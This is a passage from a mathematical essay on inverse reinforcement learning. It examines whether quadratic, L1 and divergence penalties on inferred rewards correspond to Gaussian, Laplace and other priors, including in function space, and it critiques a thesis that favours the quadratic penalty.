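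So with Gaussian noise, the equivalence between quadratic penalties and Gaussian priors also holds for functions, provided the penalty is a kernel norm. But the theorem is about the posterior mean, whereas a penalised fit to driving choices is supposed to return the most probable reward.

### The most probable function

"Most probable" needs a new definition once there is no density to maximise. Dashti and colleagues use small balls. For a fixed radius $\delta$, they look for the function whose surrounding ball of that radius has the greatest posterior probability, and then let $\delta$ shrink to zero. Every such probability tends to zero, but the ratio between two of them can have a limit. For two functions $f$ and $g$ with finite kernel norm, they prove that

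$$\frac{\Pr(\text{ball around } f)}{\Pr(\text{ball around } g)}\;\longrightarrow\;\exp\big(I(g)-I(f)\big),\qquad I(f)=\Phi(f)+\tfrac12\|f\|_k^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the negative log-likelihood. The MAP estimates are exactly the minimisers of $I$. There may be several of them if $\Phi$ is not convex. For a prior centred on $m$, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12\|f-m\|_k^2$, and it is finite only if the departure from the centre has a finite norm.

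The theorem requires $\Phi$ to have a lower bound and to change smoothly enough with $f$. A softmax likelihood for a finite record of choices meets both conditions if the prior produces continuous rewards, the range of states is bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is never below zero, which gives the lower bound. Changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes every $Q$ and every $V$ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the log-probability of each recorded action changes by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

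Dashti and colleagues warn that discretising the function, applying the finite formula and taking the limit can identify the wrong functional. They also point to an earlier proof that works only in finite dimensions because it assumes that functions drawn from the prior have a finite norm. *MAP Estimates in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2014) later proposed a weaker definition, based on where a derivative of the log posterior is zero, to connect the small-ball definition with minimisation.

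### Functions drawn from the prior have infinite norm

The assumption in that earlier proof fails for every Gaussian process with an infinite-dimensional kernel space. Brownian motion is the easiest case to check. It is a random path on $[0,1]$ that starts at zero and has covariance $\min(x,x')$, and its squared kernel norm is $\int f'(x)^2\,dx$. On a grid of $n$ equal steps, the corresponding penalty is

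$$n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-f_{j-1})^2 .$$

For the straight line $f(x)=x$, this penalty equals 1 on every grid. A random path has independent steps with variance $1/n$, so each of the $n$ terms has expected value 1 and the expected penalty is $n$. Subdividing a grid never lowers the penalty, so for a random path it grows without limit as the grid gets finer, with probability one.

Kanagawa and colleagues give the general theorem. They also present a popular heuristic based on writing the random function as a series of independent components, where the sum of the first $m$ components has an expected squared norm of $m$. They stress that this is not a proof, because the series converges in too weak a sense. They instead use Driscoll's zero-one law, under which a random function belongs to a given kernel space with probability either zero or one.

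If 1,000 rewards have independent $N(0,1)$ priors, the most probable list is all zeros, with a sum of squares of zero, but almost every list drawn from the prior has a sum of squares between 900 and 1,100. When the unknown is a function, this gap between the most probable draw and a typical one becomes infinite.

The kernel norm therefore describes the estimate, and a typical function under the prior looks quite different. The matching Gaussian process gives probability zero to functions with a small kernel norm, so it contradicts a designer who defends a smoothness penalty by saying that the true reward surely has one. The mismatch can be large. In *Discretization-invariant Bayesian inversion and Besov space priors*, Lassas, Saksman and Siltanen (2009) find it curious that draws from a widely used "smoothness prior" for two-dimensional images are almost surely not even square-integrable,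 let alone differentiable.

In other cases the gap is modest. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, random functions belong to a kernel space only slightly larger than the original. For example, if a periodic kernel's space consists of functions with two square-integrable derivatives, functions drawn from the process almost surely have one such derivative but not two. Functions of finite norm can still approximate these draws well, so Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two approaches. A designer can use the penalty and the process together, but should check the prior by simulating rewards from it, since the smoothness of a penalised fit is a misleading guide to the smoothness of those rewards.

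### White noise, smoothness and a chain of three states

The plain penalty $\Omega_2$ corresponds to a white-noise prior, under which the reward at each state-action pair is independent of every other. In the earlier example, a rating of waiting at 50 km/h would not change the estimate at 51 km/h. When speed is continuous, past ratings are therefore of almost no use for new encounters, because a driver will almost never meet two cars at exactly the same speed.

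The strength of the prior also depends on how finely the range of speeds is divided. Suppose the range is split into $n$ equal cells and each cell's reward has an independent $N(0,1)$ prior. The average reward over the lower half of the range then has variance $2/n$, so its standard deviation is 0.45 with 10 cells and 0.045 with 1,000. An analyst who refines the grid without changing the penalty unintentionally assumes that the average reward over any fixed stretch of speeds is almost certainly close to zero.

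Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, defines reward priors that avoid this. His subject is zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without a reward and must then perform well as soon as somebody supplies one. Nobody infers a reward from behaviour in that setting, but the designer still needs a prior over the rewards that might come up. With $\rho$ for the distribution of states in the training data, his white-noise prior is

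$$\beta(r)\propto\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,r(s)^2\big).$$

Replacing the plain sum with the average over $\rho$ gives each reward on the grid of $n$ equally common cells precision $1/n$, and hence variance $n$. The average reward over half the range then has variance 2 however fine the grid, but the variance at any single speed grows without limit as the grid is refined. In the continuous limit, the prior is white noise, which has well-defined averages over regions but no value at a point.

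Ollivier's second prior, the Dirichlet prior, also penalises differences between the rewards of consecutive states in the data:

$$\beta(r)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big]-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,r(s)^2\Big),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

The $\alpha$ term, a ridge, keeps the precision matrix positive definite. Both priors are Gaussian and both penalties are quadratic.

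A chain of three states, with the middle reward known to be 1, shows how much the covariance matters. Under white noise centred on zero, the penalty is $r_1^2+1+r_3^2$, and the best guess for each neighbour is 0. Under a smoothness prior with a ridge of 0.5 and, for simplicity, sums instead of averages, the penalty is

$$(r_1-1)^2+(1-r_3)^2+0.5\,(r_1^2+1+r_3^2).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r_1$ to zero gives $(r_1-1)+0.5\,r_1=0$, so $r_1=2/3$, and by symmetry $r_3=2/3$. A ridge of 0.1 would give 0.91, and a ridge of 2 would give 1/3. Replacing the differences with sums, as in $(r_1+1)^2$, gives $-2/3$ with the original ridge. This penalty would suit a chain where a good state usually has bad neighbours.

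All of these are Gaussian priors with the same mean. Koev's thesis describes "a Gaussian prior over the function space", but that description leaves the rewards of neighbouring states undetermined until we specify the covariance. In IRL, the covariance largely determines the inferred rewards, because most states have little or no data of their own.

Choosing a covariance leaves open whether the prior should be Gaussian. Ollivier finds that agents trained for Gaussian rewards can learn oddly narrow skills. Suppose an agent can go to any of ten states and stay there, and the states' rewards are independent and standard normal. The agent may learn only one number about the rewards, a weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. It then goes to the state with the highest expected reward. That reward averages about 0.4 times the gap between the largest and smallest weights. Ten weights of equal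 size, half of them negative, give 0.25. Putting all the weight on two states, with opposite signs, gives 0.56, the maximum. So the optimal agent compares two states, goes to the better one and ignores the other eight.

Ollivier shows that the same pattern holds for every Gaussian prior, including smooth ones, when the agent can reach every state and values the future almost as much as the present. The covariance only affects which two states are compared. He thinks Gaussian priors may therefore not match the rewards people care about, and suggests mixing in sparse priors that place reward at a few random states.

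### Refining the grid

Smooth priors blur abrupt changes in a reward function. A driver's reward, for example, may drop sharply at the speed where stopping in time becomes impossible. Image analysts have the same problem with the outlines of objects, and many use a total-variation penalty, $\alpha\sum_j|u_j-u_{j-1}|$. This L1 penalty on differences between neighbours tolerates a few large jumps.

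*Can one use total variation prior for edge-preserving Bayesian inversion?* (Lassas and Siltanen, 2004) examines what happens to the total variation prior as the grid gets finer. Under that prior, the function is a random walk whose steps between neighbouring points have independent Laplace distributions with variance $2/\alpha^2$, apart from a condition that the function return to zero at the end. With $\alpha=135$, the total of 64 steps has a standard deviation of 0.08, and the total of 4,096 steps has a standard deviation of 0.67, so if $\alpha$ is fixed, the functions vary more as the grid gets finer. Increasing $\alpha$ in proportion to the square root of the number of steps keeps the spread constant. But by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent steps is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each step. The prior therefore converges to a Brownian bridge,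 which is a Gaussian process, and loses its tolerance for jumps.

They proved that no choice of weight gives useful limits for both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean:

| Penalty on differences | Weight as the grid is refined | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Fixed | Converges | Converges to the same function |
| Absolute | Fixed | Converges, at least along a subsequence | Has no limit |
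| Absolute | Grows with the square root of the grid size | Shrinks to zero | Converges to a smooth function |

(In the first row, the weight multiplies an approximation to $\int u'(x)^2\,dx$, so the factor in front of the sum of squares grows with the grid.)

Their numerical example was a step function that a row of 30 pixels measured with slight noise. With the squared penalty, estimates on grids of 63 to 4,095 points agreed to within 0.003 at the coarsest grid's points. The results for the absolute penalty matched the theory, although sampling for one posterior mean on the finest grid took 520 hours and still had not fully converged.

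This supports the Gaussian in function space, because a properly scaled squared penalty on differences represents the same belief on every grid, while its total-variation counterpart does not. The same reasoning applies to an L1 penalty on the values themselves. If each of $n$ cells has an independent Laplace prior, scaled so that averages over regions keep a constant spread, then by the central limit theorem the prior tends to white noise as $n$ grows. Ollivier notes that his sparse priors also tend to white noise, with suitable scaling, as the number of randomly placed rewards increases.

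The support has limits. If only the MAP estimate is needed, it converges with a fixed total-variation weight. The plain squared penalty with a fixed weight fails the same test, as the shrinking averages showed. Lassas and colleagues proved that non-Gaussian Besov priors pass it, keeping their meaning as the grid is refined. These priors describe a function by its wavelet coefficients, each of which measures detail of one size at one place. In the case they highlight for images, the coefficients have independent Laplace priors, which give an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Refining the grid adds coefficients for finer detail without changing the distribution of the coarse ones, so the steps never add up to a Gaussian.

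Dashti, Harris and Stuart (2011), in *Besov Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, applied this construction to problems where the measurements may depend nonlinearly on the unknown, as choices depend on rewards. *Cauchy difference priors for edge-preserving Bayesian inversion* (2016) instead keeps the random walk but gives its steps Cauchy distributions. The usual central limit theorem does not apply to these steps because their tails are too heavy, and a sum of Cauchy steps is again Cauchy, so large jumps can remain as the discretization is refined. The paper relies mainly on numerical experiments and leaves a rigorous proof of invariance to later work.

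### Penalties on network weights

In practice, a reward over continuous states is usually the output of a neural network. Weight decay, a common quadratic penalty, applies to the network's weights and corresponds to a Gaussian prior on them. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x)=\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x)$, this prior gives a Gaussian process on rewards, with covariance $\tau^2\sum_i\varphi_i(x)\varphi_i(x')$. Real networks multiply weights together, so a Gaussian prior on their weights no longer gives a Gaussian process on rewards.

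The smallest example has two weights and one input, $r(x)=w_1w_2x$. If both weights have standard normal priors, the slope $c=w_1w_2$ has a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a given slope $c$, the smallest possible value of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is $2|c|$, which occurs when the two weights have equal magnitude. A quadratic penalty on the weights therefore gives the same slope as an L1 penalty on the slope, so weight decay encourages sparsity here even if the designer chose it to avoid sparsity.

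Some researchers use random neural networks directly as a prior over rewards. Ollivier says it is unclear how much that choice affects performance.

Penalising the network's outputs, as $\Omega_2$ does, avoids this distortion but doesn't put a Gaussian process prior on the network's functions. The penalty applies only to the state-action pairs where it is evaluated, and it treats the rewards at those pairs as independent. At all other pairs, the reward depends on the architecture and the training procedure, neither of which appears in the stated prior.

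### When the network computes Q

IQ-Learn, the method that Koev extends, adds a further step. Its network outputs $Q$, and the reward follows from

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $V$ is the softened maximum of $Q$ in each state.

For finitely many states and actions with known dynamics, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$. A Gaussian prior on $r$ therefore implies a prior on $Q$, which the change-of-variables rule gives. The derivative of $V(s')$ with respect to $Q(s',b)$ is the policy's probability $\pi(b\mid s')$, so the matrix of derivatives of $r$ with respect to $Q$ is $I-\gamma P_Q$. Here $P_Q$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the softmax policy for $Q$. The density of $Q$ is

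$$p(Q)=p_r\big(r(Q)\big)\,\det(I-\gamma P_Q).$$

The resulting prior on $Q$ is not Gaussian. The reward is a nonlinear function of $Q$, so a quadratic in $r$ is not a quadratic in $Q$. The Jacobian determinant also varies with $Q$, because the policy depends on $Q$.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a driver who waits at the junction faces the same choice again a moment later, while going ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, the determinant is $1-0.9\,\pi(\text{wait})$, which falls from 1 for a driver who never waits towards 0.1 for one who always does. Suppose also that the two rewards have independent $N(0,1)$ priors and there is no data. The most probable rewards are then both 0, and a soft-optimal driver with those rewards waits 84% of the time, because each further choice earns another bonus for unpredictability. If we instead include the determinant and maximise over $Q$, the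 rewards are about −0.68 for waiting and 0.07 for going, and the driver waits 47% of the time.

As with the single choice earlier, each answer is the most probable one on its own scale. Where waiting is very likely, a region of $Q$ values maps to a much smaller region of rewards and so contains less probability. The small-ball definition of the MAP estimate also depends on the scale, because a ball of rewards does not map to a ball of $Q$ functions.

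A fit that searches over $Q$ but penalises $r$, with no determinant term, finds the same reward as a search over $r$, because changing the search variable does not change the minimum. If the data term is a log-likelihood, this is the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, but the corresponding $Q$ is generally not the most probable $Q$. Probabilities computed from the full posterior do not depend on the choice of variable. For example, the probability that this driver waits more than half the time is the same whether one computes it from rewards or from $Q$.

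## Sparsity penalties and what is special about the Gaussian

The algebra that turns a Gaussian prior into a quadratic penalty also turns a Laplace prior into an L1 penalty. Give each reward an independent Laplace prior with centre $m_j$ and scale $b$:

$$P(r)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{2b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|r_j-m_j|}{b}\right),\qquad -\log P(r)=\frac1b\sum_j|r_j-m_j|+J\log(2b).$$

The MAP estimate therefore minimises $L(r)+\lambda\,\Omega_1(r)$ with target $m$ and $\lambda=1/b$, and the steps again work in reverse. Koev's first premise, that the quadratic penalty is exactly a Gaussian prior, is true for finitely many rewards, but it gives the quadratic no advantage over L1, because L1 also has an exact Bayesian interpretation.

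### What each prior does to an observation

A fair comparison gives both priors the same variance. A Laplace distribution has variance $2b^2$, so unit variance means $b=1/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda=\sqrt2$. Suppose a driver rates waiting once, the noise has variance 1, and the target is zero. The Gaussian prior halves the rating, whatever it is. The Laplace prior leads to minimising

$$\tfrac12(y-r)^2+\sqrt2\,|r|,$$

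which subtracts $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from a large positive rating and adds it to a large negative one. For any rating between $-1.41$ and $1.41$, the penalty rises faster than the fit improves in either direction, so the estimate stays at exactly zero. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

| Prior and estimate | Rating of 0.5 | Rating of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, MAP or posterior mean | 0.25 | 1 |
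| Laplace, MAP | 0 | 0.59 |
| Laplace, posterior mean | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The last row is much closer to the first than to the second. Two analysts with these priors would have similar average beliefs about the driver after either rating. Most of the visible difference between the penalties arises because a penalised fit reports the peak of the posterior, and the Laplace prior has a sharp corner there. (For ratings above about 2.8 the order reverses and L1 shrinks less than the quadratic, which matters for very large observations.)

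The L1 penalty also has a threshold when the data are choices. In the earlier example of a driver who waited once, two Gaussian priors with variance 2 gave a MAP reward difference of 1.04. With Laplace priors of the same variance, the difference stays at zero after one or two observed waits. Three waits raise it to 0.69, compared with 1.76 under the Gaussians. In a one-step choice, a single recorded action cannot move this L1 estimate away from any target, because the log-likelihood changes by less than 1 per unit of reward while the penalty rises by exactly 1. Many IRL datasets contain states that the expert visited only once, so this could leave large parts of a target unchanged.

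### Whether exact agreement misstates a soft preference

Koev's second premise was that L1 misstates a soft preference, because the reward would match the target at most state-action pairs and "depart sharply on others". He is right that the fit agrees exactly with the target at many points. If the true deviations from the target follow the unit-variance Laplace prior and each pair has one rating with unit noise, about 71% of the MAP estimates equal the target exactly, although none of the true rewards do. "Sharply" is less accurate for this kind of fit, since a rating that differs from the target by 1.5, just over the threshold, moves the estimate only 0.09 from the target.

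But the exact agreement is a property of the estimate. Like the Gaussian, the Laplace prior gives probability zero to exact agreement at any pair, and enough data will override either prior. In that sense both express soft preferences. They differ in the kind of error they make likely. A quadratic penalty is the same for an error of 0.1 at each of 100 pairs as for an error of 1 at a single pair. An L1 penalty is ten times as large for the scattered errors. So the quadratic suits a target that is slightly wrong everywhere, while L1 suits a target that is about right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. A designer who wrote a sensible rule for ordinary junctions but forgot about ambulances would have a target of the second kind.

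Koev also objects that sparsity penalties lack semantic direction, because they eliminate variables instead of guiding the reward towards an interpretation. This is a fair objection to an L1 penalty centred on zero, and he also raises it against the zero-centred quadratic in IQ-Learn. But it doesn't apply to the L1 penalty he considers and rejects, which has the same designed target as his quadratic.

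Whether L1 is a poor choice therefore depends on the domain.

### Sparse rewards in early IRL

Ng and Russell used an L1 penalty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the problem out in full. The observer knows the expert's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal, which gives a set of linear inequalities on the rewards $r(s)$. Among the rewards that satisfy them, the method maximises

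$$\sum_s \text{margin}_s(r)-\lambda\sum_s|r(s)|,\qquad |r(s)|\le r_{\max},$$

where the margin is the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and the best alternative. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the intuition behind the penalty was that small rewards, non-zero in only a few states, make a simpler explanation. That is a preference about explanations, and it requires no claim about how often real rewards are zero.

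L1 behaves differently here than it did with ratings. If there are only two actions, the total margin is a weighted sum $\sum_s g_s r(s)$. Ignoring the optimality inequalities, the best reward in a state is zero when $|g_s|<\lambda$ and jumps to the bound $\pm r_{\max}$ when $|g_s|>\lambda$. This matches Koev's description of sharp departures, but it comes from combining the L1 penalty with a linear measure of fit. A quadratic penalty would give $r(s)=g_s/(2\lambda)$ wherever that lies within the bound, so the reward would be non-zero almost everywhere.

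Zhu and colleagues prove that above a certain $\lambda$ the solution is a reward of zero everywhere, and they recommend searching for a value just below that threshold to get the simplest useful reward. They tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, compared with about 0 for a random reward, and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. They did not try other penalties on the same grid, so we can't tell from this experiment whether sparsity helped.

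Komanduru and Honorio derived an L1 penalty from a geometric analysis of which rewards make a given policy optimal. If each action can lead to only a few states, the number of samples their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs. They too justify the penalty with a performance guarantee rather than a belief about rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's method returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, but they omit the proof for lack of space. The equivalence can't be exact with a properly normalised softmax likelihood. Doubling every reward doubles Ng and Russell's objective, so their method has to bound the rewards. A softmax log-likelihood never rises above zero, so adding the L1 penalty gives a finite answer without a bound.

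### Choosing a prior for the domain

Ramachandran and Amir choose the prior on rewards to suit the problem. They suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

These categories are sensible, but the distributions don't fit them very well. Only 8% of rewards lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero under a Gaussian prior, and 13% under a Laplace prior, so neither prior makes most rewards negligible. Their Beta prior has equal peaks at the two ends of the range. It puts about a fifth of states in the top tenth of possible rewards, which is a lot of goals for a planning problem, and another fifth in the bottom tenth. A lopsided Beta distribution would be closer to what they describe.

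For adventure games they use an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, because neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For instance, when an agent picks up a treasure chest, it no longer matters whether a door is locked. The logarithm of this prior contains products of neighbouring rewards, so it is quadratic, like a Gaussian's. But it has no squared terms to keep individual rewards small, so the prior is a probability distribution only if the rewards are bounded.

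In their main experiment, Bayesian IRL, using the posterior mean under a uniform prior, recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method. However, they drew the true rewards from independent Gaussians, which are not sparse, and they simulated imperfect experts, while Ng and Russell's method assumes an optimal one, so the result is not evidence against an L1 penalty in domains with sparse rewards.

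### Sparsity in how rewards change

A reward can also be simple without being zero in most places. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards change over time, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty, goes to find water and then returns home. For a soft-optimal policy $\pi_t$, every reward of the form

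$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, whatever function $\nu$ is, provided that it is zero at the end. From this large set, Shehab and colleagues select a reward that switches as few times as possible.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch of time that one unchanging reward can explain, then does the same for the steps before it. Checking a stretch only requires solving linear equations, and they prove that the procedure finds the minimum number of switches, so no L1 approximation is necessary.

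They tested it on ten random problems in a 5-by-5 grid, with 50 time steps and five switches each. The algorithm found every switch when given the exact policy or one estimated from 8 million trajectories, but it found only 3.5 on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It never reported more switches than there were. Eight million trajectories is a lot of data for such a small grid, so the method may be hard to use on records of real behaviour.

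The rewards in this test started as random numbers between 0 and 1 in every state, so an L1 penalty on the rewards themselves would have misdescribed them. So would a quadratic penalty on their changes. Suppose a reward rises by 1. One jump has a squared penalty of 1, while ten steps of 0.1 have a total of only 0.1, so the quadratic favours a gradual drift. Counting the switches favours the jump by ten to one. (An L1 penalty on the changes is indifferent between them, an example of the ties that L1 often produces.)

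Their second method assumes that the rewards at all times are weighted sums of a few unknown features. A matrix of these rewards with one column per time step therefore has low rank, meaning that every column is a combination of a few columns. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which amounts to an L1 penalty on those values. In the test, the true features were being at home and being at the water, and their weights followed a Gaussian random walk.

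They then moved the learned reward to a new grid with some passages blocked, and measured how well its optimal policy predicted truly optimal behaviour there. The log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward's own policy. Two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, both worse than reusing the old grid's policy (−1.285). The lower-scoring method correctly assumed that the weights in this simulation followed a Gaussian random walk, yet it did worse than a penalty that had no matching model of the weights. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because that method learned rewards that depend only on the state and could not handle as many demonstrations when they compared the learned features, and because the true reward had low rank by construction.

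### The Laplace prior as a belief in sparsity

Someone who expects most deviations from the target to be exactly zero has good reason to use an L1 penalty, but the Laplace prior doesn't express that belief, because no reward drawn from it is exactly on target. The posterior mean isn't sparse either, as the table of ratings showed.

The full posterior is even worse. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, the target is exactly right at all of them, and each has one rating with unit noise. With the common penalty weight $\sqrt{2\log 1000}\approx3.7$, which is just large enough that the noise rarely crosses the threshold, the MAP estimate is perfect in about four datasets out of five. But typical draws from the posterior and from the prior are both about 12 away from the truth, measured by the square root of the summed squared errors. An analyst who used this posterior for error bars would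 report large uncertainty around an exactly correct estimate.

Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015) proved the general result in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*. With the penalty weights that make the L1 estimate work well, the matching posterior can concentrate around a sparse truth much more slowly than the estimate converges to it. They showed that a different family of priors avoids this problem by placing a lump of probability on exactly zero and spreading the rest over other values.

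A Gaussian prior with the same variance as that Laplace prior does no better in the example. Its posterior draws are also about 12 away from the truth, and its MAP estimate is never exactly right. So L1 works for sparse problems because of how its MAP estimate behaves, and the Laplace prior explains little of that success.

### Why a penalty does not reveal a prior

The case for the quadratic penalty assumes that a penalty has only one Bayesian interpretation, as the negative logarithm of a prior. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (2011), Gribonval showed that this interpretation is one of several. Under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean also minimises a sum of squared errors plus a penalty, and that penalty is usually not the negative log prior.

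With one rating and unit noise, the proof is short. Let $\psi(y)$ be the posterior mean after a rating of $y$, under any prior that leaves some uncertainty. Its slope equals the posterior variance, so $\psi$ always increases, and each possible estimate comes from exactly one rating. We can therefore define a penalty $\Omega$ through its slope, $\Omega'(\psi(z))=z-\psi(z)$. At the point $r=\psi(z)$, the slope of $\tfrac12(y-r)^2+\Omega(r)$ is

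$$\psi(z)-y+z-\psi(z)=z-y.$$

This is negative when $z<y$ and positive when $z>y$, so the minimum is at $\psi(y)$, the posterior mean.

For the unit-variance Laplace prior, this construction gives a smoothed version of the L1 penalty. It is roughly quadratic near zero and straightens out further away, with a slope approaching $\sqrt2$. This penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of some smoother prior, which makes the estimate a MAP estimate, or as the penalty that yields the posterior mean under the Laplace prior. Both readings give the same estimate for every rating, but they imply different beliefs about rewards. *On Bayesian Estimation And Proximity Operators* calls the automatic MAP reading a widespread misconception, and Gribonval and Machart extend the result to indirect measurements with correlated noise.

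The estimate from a plain L1 penalty cannot be a posterior mean in this setting, under any prior. Soft thresholding gives zero for every rating between −1.41 and 1.41, while a posterior mean must rise with the rating. This favours the quadratic penalty, because maximising expected reward requires the posterior mean. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a quadratic penalty gives that mean exactly, whereas L1 only approximates it. With choice data, the quadratic penalty loses this advantage too.

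### Linear estimates

Several theorems do single out the Gaussian, each by showing that only a Gaussian has a particular property. If that property is plausible for rewards, the theorem supports Koev's word "uniquely" better than the translation between penalties and priors does.

One such property is that the posterior mean is linear in the data. For a rating with unit Gaussian noise, a standard identity gives

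$$\psi(y)=y+\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the overall density of ratings. If $\psi$ is a straight line, then $\log p(y)$ is quadratic, so the ratings have a Gaussian distribution. Removing independent Gaussian noise from a Gaussian variable leaves another Gaussian, so the prior on the reward must be Gaussian as well. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate priors for exponential families*, proved a general version for a wide class of likelihoods. In each case, linearity picks out the conjugate prior, whose posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior.

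Linearity means that each additional unit in a rating moves the estimate by the same amount, however surprising the rating already was. This is convenient for computation, but it's hard to see why human rewards would be distributed in a way that makes it true. A designer with a target like the earlier one that left out ambulances would want to ignore small discrepancies as noise and take large ones seriously.

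IRL also observes choices, not ratings, and there the same requirement leads to a different prior. Suppose we want the expected probability of waiting to be linear in the number of observed waits, however many choices we record. The prior on that probability then has to be a Beta distribution. The simplest case is the uniform distribution, under which $k$ waits out of $n$ choices give an expected probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. In terms of the reward difference $d$, a uniform prior on the probability is a logistic distribution, and the matching penalty is

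$$2\log\cosh(d/2),$$

which is close to $d^2/4$ for small differences and grows like $|d|$ for large ones. So for choices between two actions, the theorem that supports a quadratic penalty for ratings supports a smoothed L1 penalty instead.

### Independence and rotation

The astronomer John Herschel and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell found another route to the Gaussian in the nineteenth century. Herschel was thinking about errors of measurement and Maxwell about the velocities of gas molecules. Suppose the components of a velocity are independent, and its probability density depends only on the speed and not the direction. For two components, let $g$ be the logarithm of each component's density and $G$ the logarithm of the joint density as a function of squared speed. Then

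$$g(x)+g(y)=G(x^2+y^2).$$

Setting $y=0$ gives $G(x^2)=g(x)+g(0)$. Substituting this back gives $G(x^2+y^2)=G(x^2)+G(y^2)-2g(0)$. The only continuous functions $G$ that satisfy this for all $x$ and $y$ are straight lines, so $g$ is quadratic and each component is Gaussian.

Rotational symmetry is a compelling assumption for gas molecules because the axes are arbitrary. Rotating them by 30 degrees gives new components that are just as meaningful as the old ones. But each axis of a reward function is a particular action in a particular state. A 30-degree rotation would mix the reward for waiting at one junction with the reward for overtaking on a motorway, and the mixture would not be useful. Rotational symmetry also requires that an error of 0.1 at each of 100 state-action pairs be exactly as plausible as an error of 1 at one of them, since both lie at the same distance from the target. The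 quadratic and L1 penalties disagree about this comparison, so using the symmetry to justify the quadratic penalty is circular.

The rotation by 45 degrees is an exception. It turns the rewards for waiting and going into their sum and difference (up to scale), and choices reveal the difference. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the sum and difference are independent, so we would learn nothing about the overall level of the rewards from how strongly a driver prefers waiting. Under Laplace priors, a large difference makes a wider range of sums plausible. The Laplace assumption seems at least as reasonable, because situations with a lot at stake may well have both larger differences between actions and more extreme rewards overall.

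The theorem also covers only Gaussians that have the same variance in every direction. This excludes the smooth priors that link neighbouring states, which a reward over continuous speeds needs.

### Maximum entropy

Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Let $g$ be the Gaussian and $p$ any other density with the same mean and covariance. Because $\log g$ is quadratic, it has the same average under $p$ and $g$. The entropy of $g$ minus the entropy of $p$ therefore equals the KL divergence from $p$ to $g$, which is never negative.

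The maximum-entropy argument favors the Gaussian only when the covariance is known and nothing else is, so it is weaker than it looks for someone who knows little about the rewards. If only the average absolute deviation from the target is known, the Laplace distribution has the highest entropy, and if only the range is known, the uniform does. With variance fixed at 1, the Gaussian has entropy 1.42 and the Laplace 1.35. With average absolute deviation fixed at 1, the Laplace has 1.69 and the Gaussian 1.64. Choosing between the two penalties on this basis therefore means choosing which measure of spread to treat as known, although nobody has measured the spread.

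The entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a distribution over rewards has maximum entropy, the distribution it implies over the driver's choice probabilities generally does not, even if the constraints describe the same facts.

Ramachandran and Amir use the principle of maximum entropy more cautiously. They cite it to justify treating the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed when no other information is available. They choose the shape of the distribution separately, according to the kind of problem.

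## Divergence penalties and the priors they imply

Koev's third premise, that KL divergence compares probability distributions and rewards are not distributions, is correct. KL takes the logarithm of a ratio, so it is undefined for a pair of rewards such as 0.5 and −0.5. But IRL methods seldom use a divergence to compare rewards. Some use it to keep a policy close to a reference policy. Others use it to make the learner's occupancy measure resemble the expert's, and this use is equivalent to a penalty on the reward, with its own prior.

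### Penalties on policies

The soft-optimal policy maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. This bonus is already a divergence penalty, because a policy's entropy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from choosing actions uniformly at random. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) replaces the entropy bonus with other strongly concave ones and works out which reward then explains the expert's behavior.

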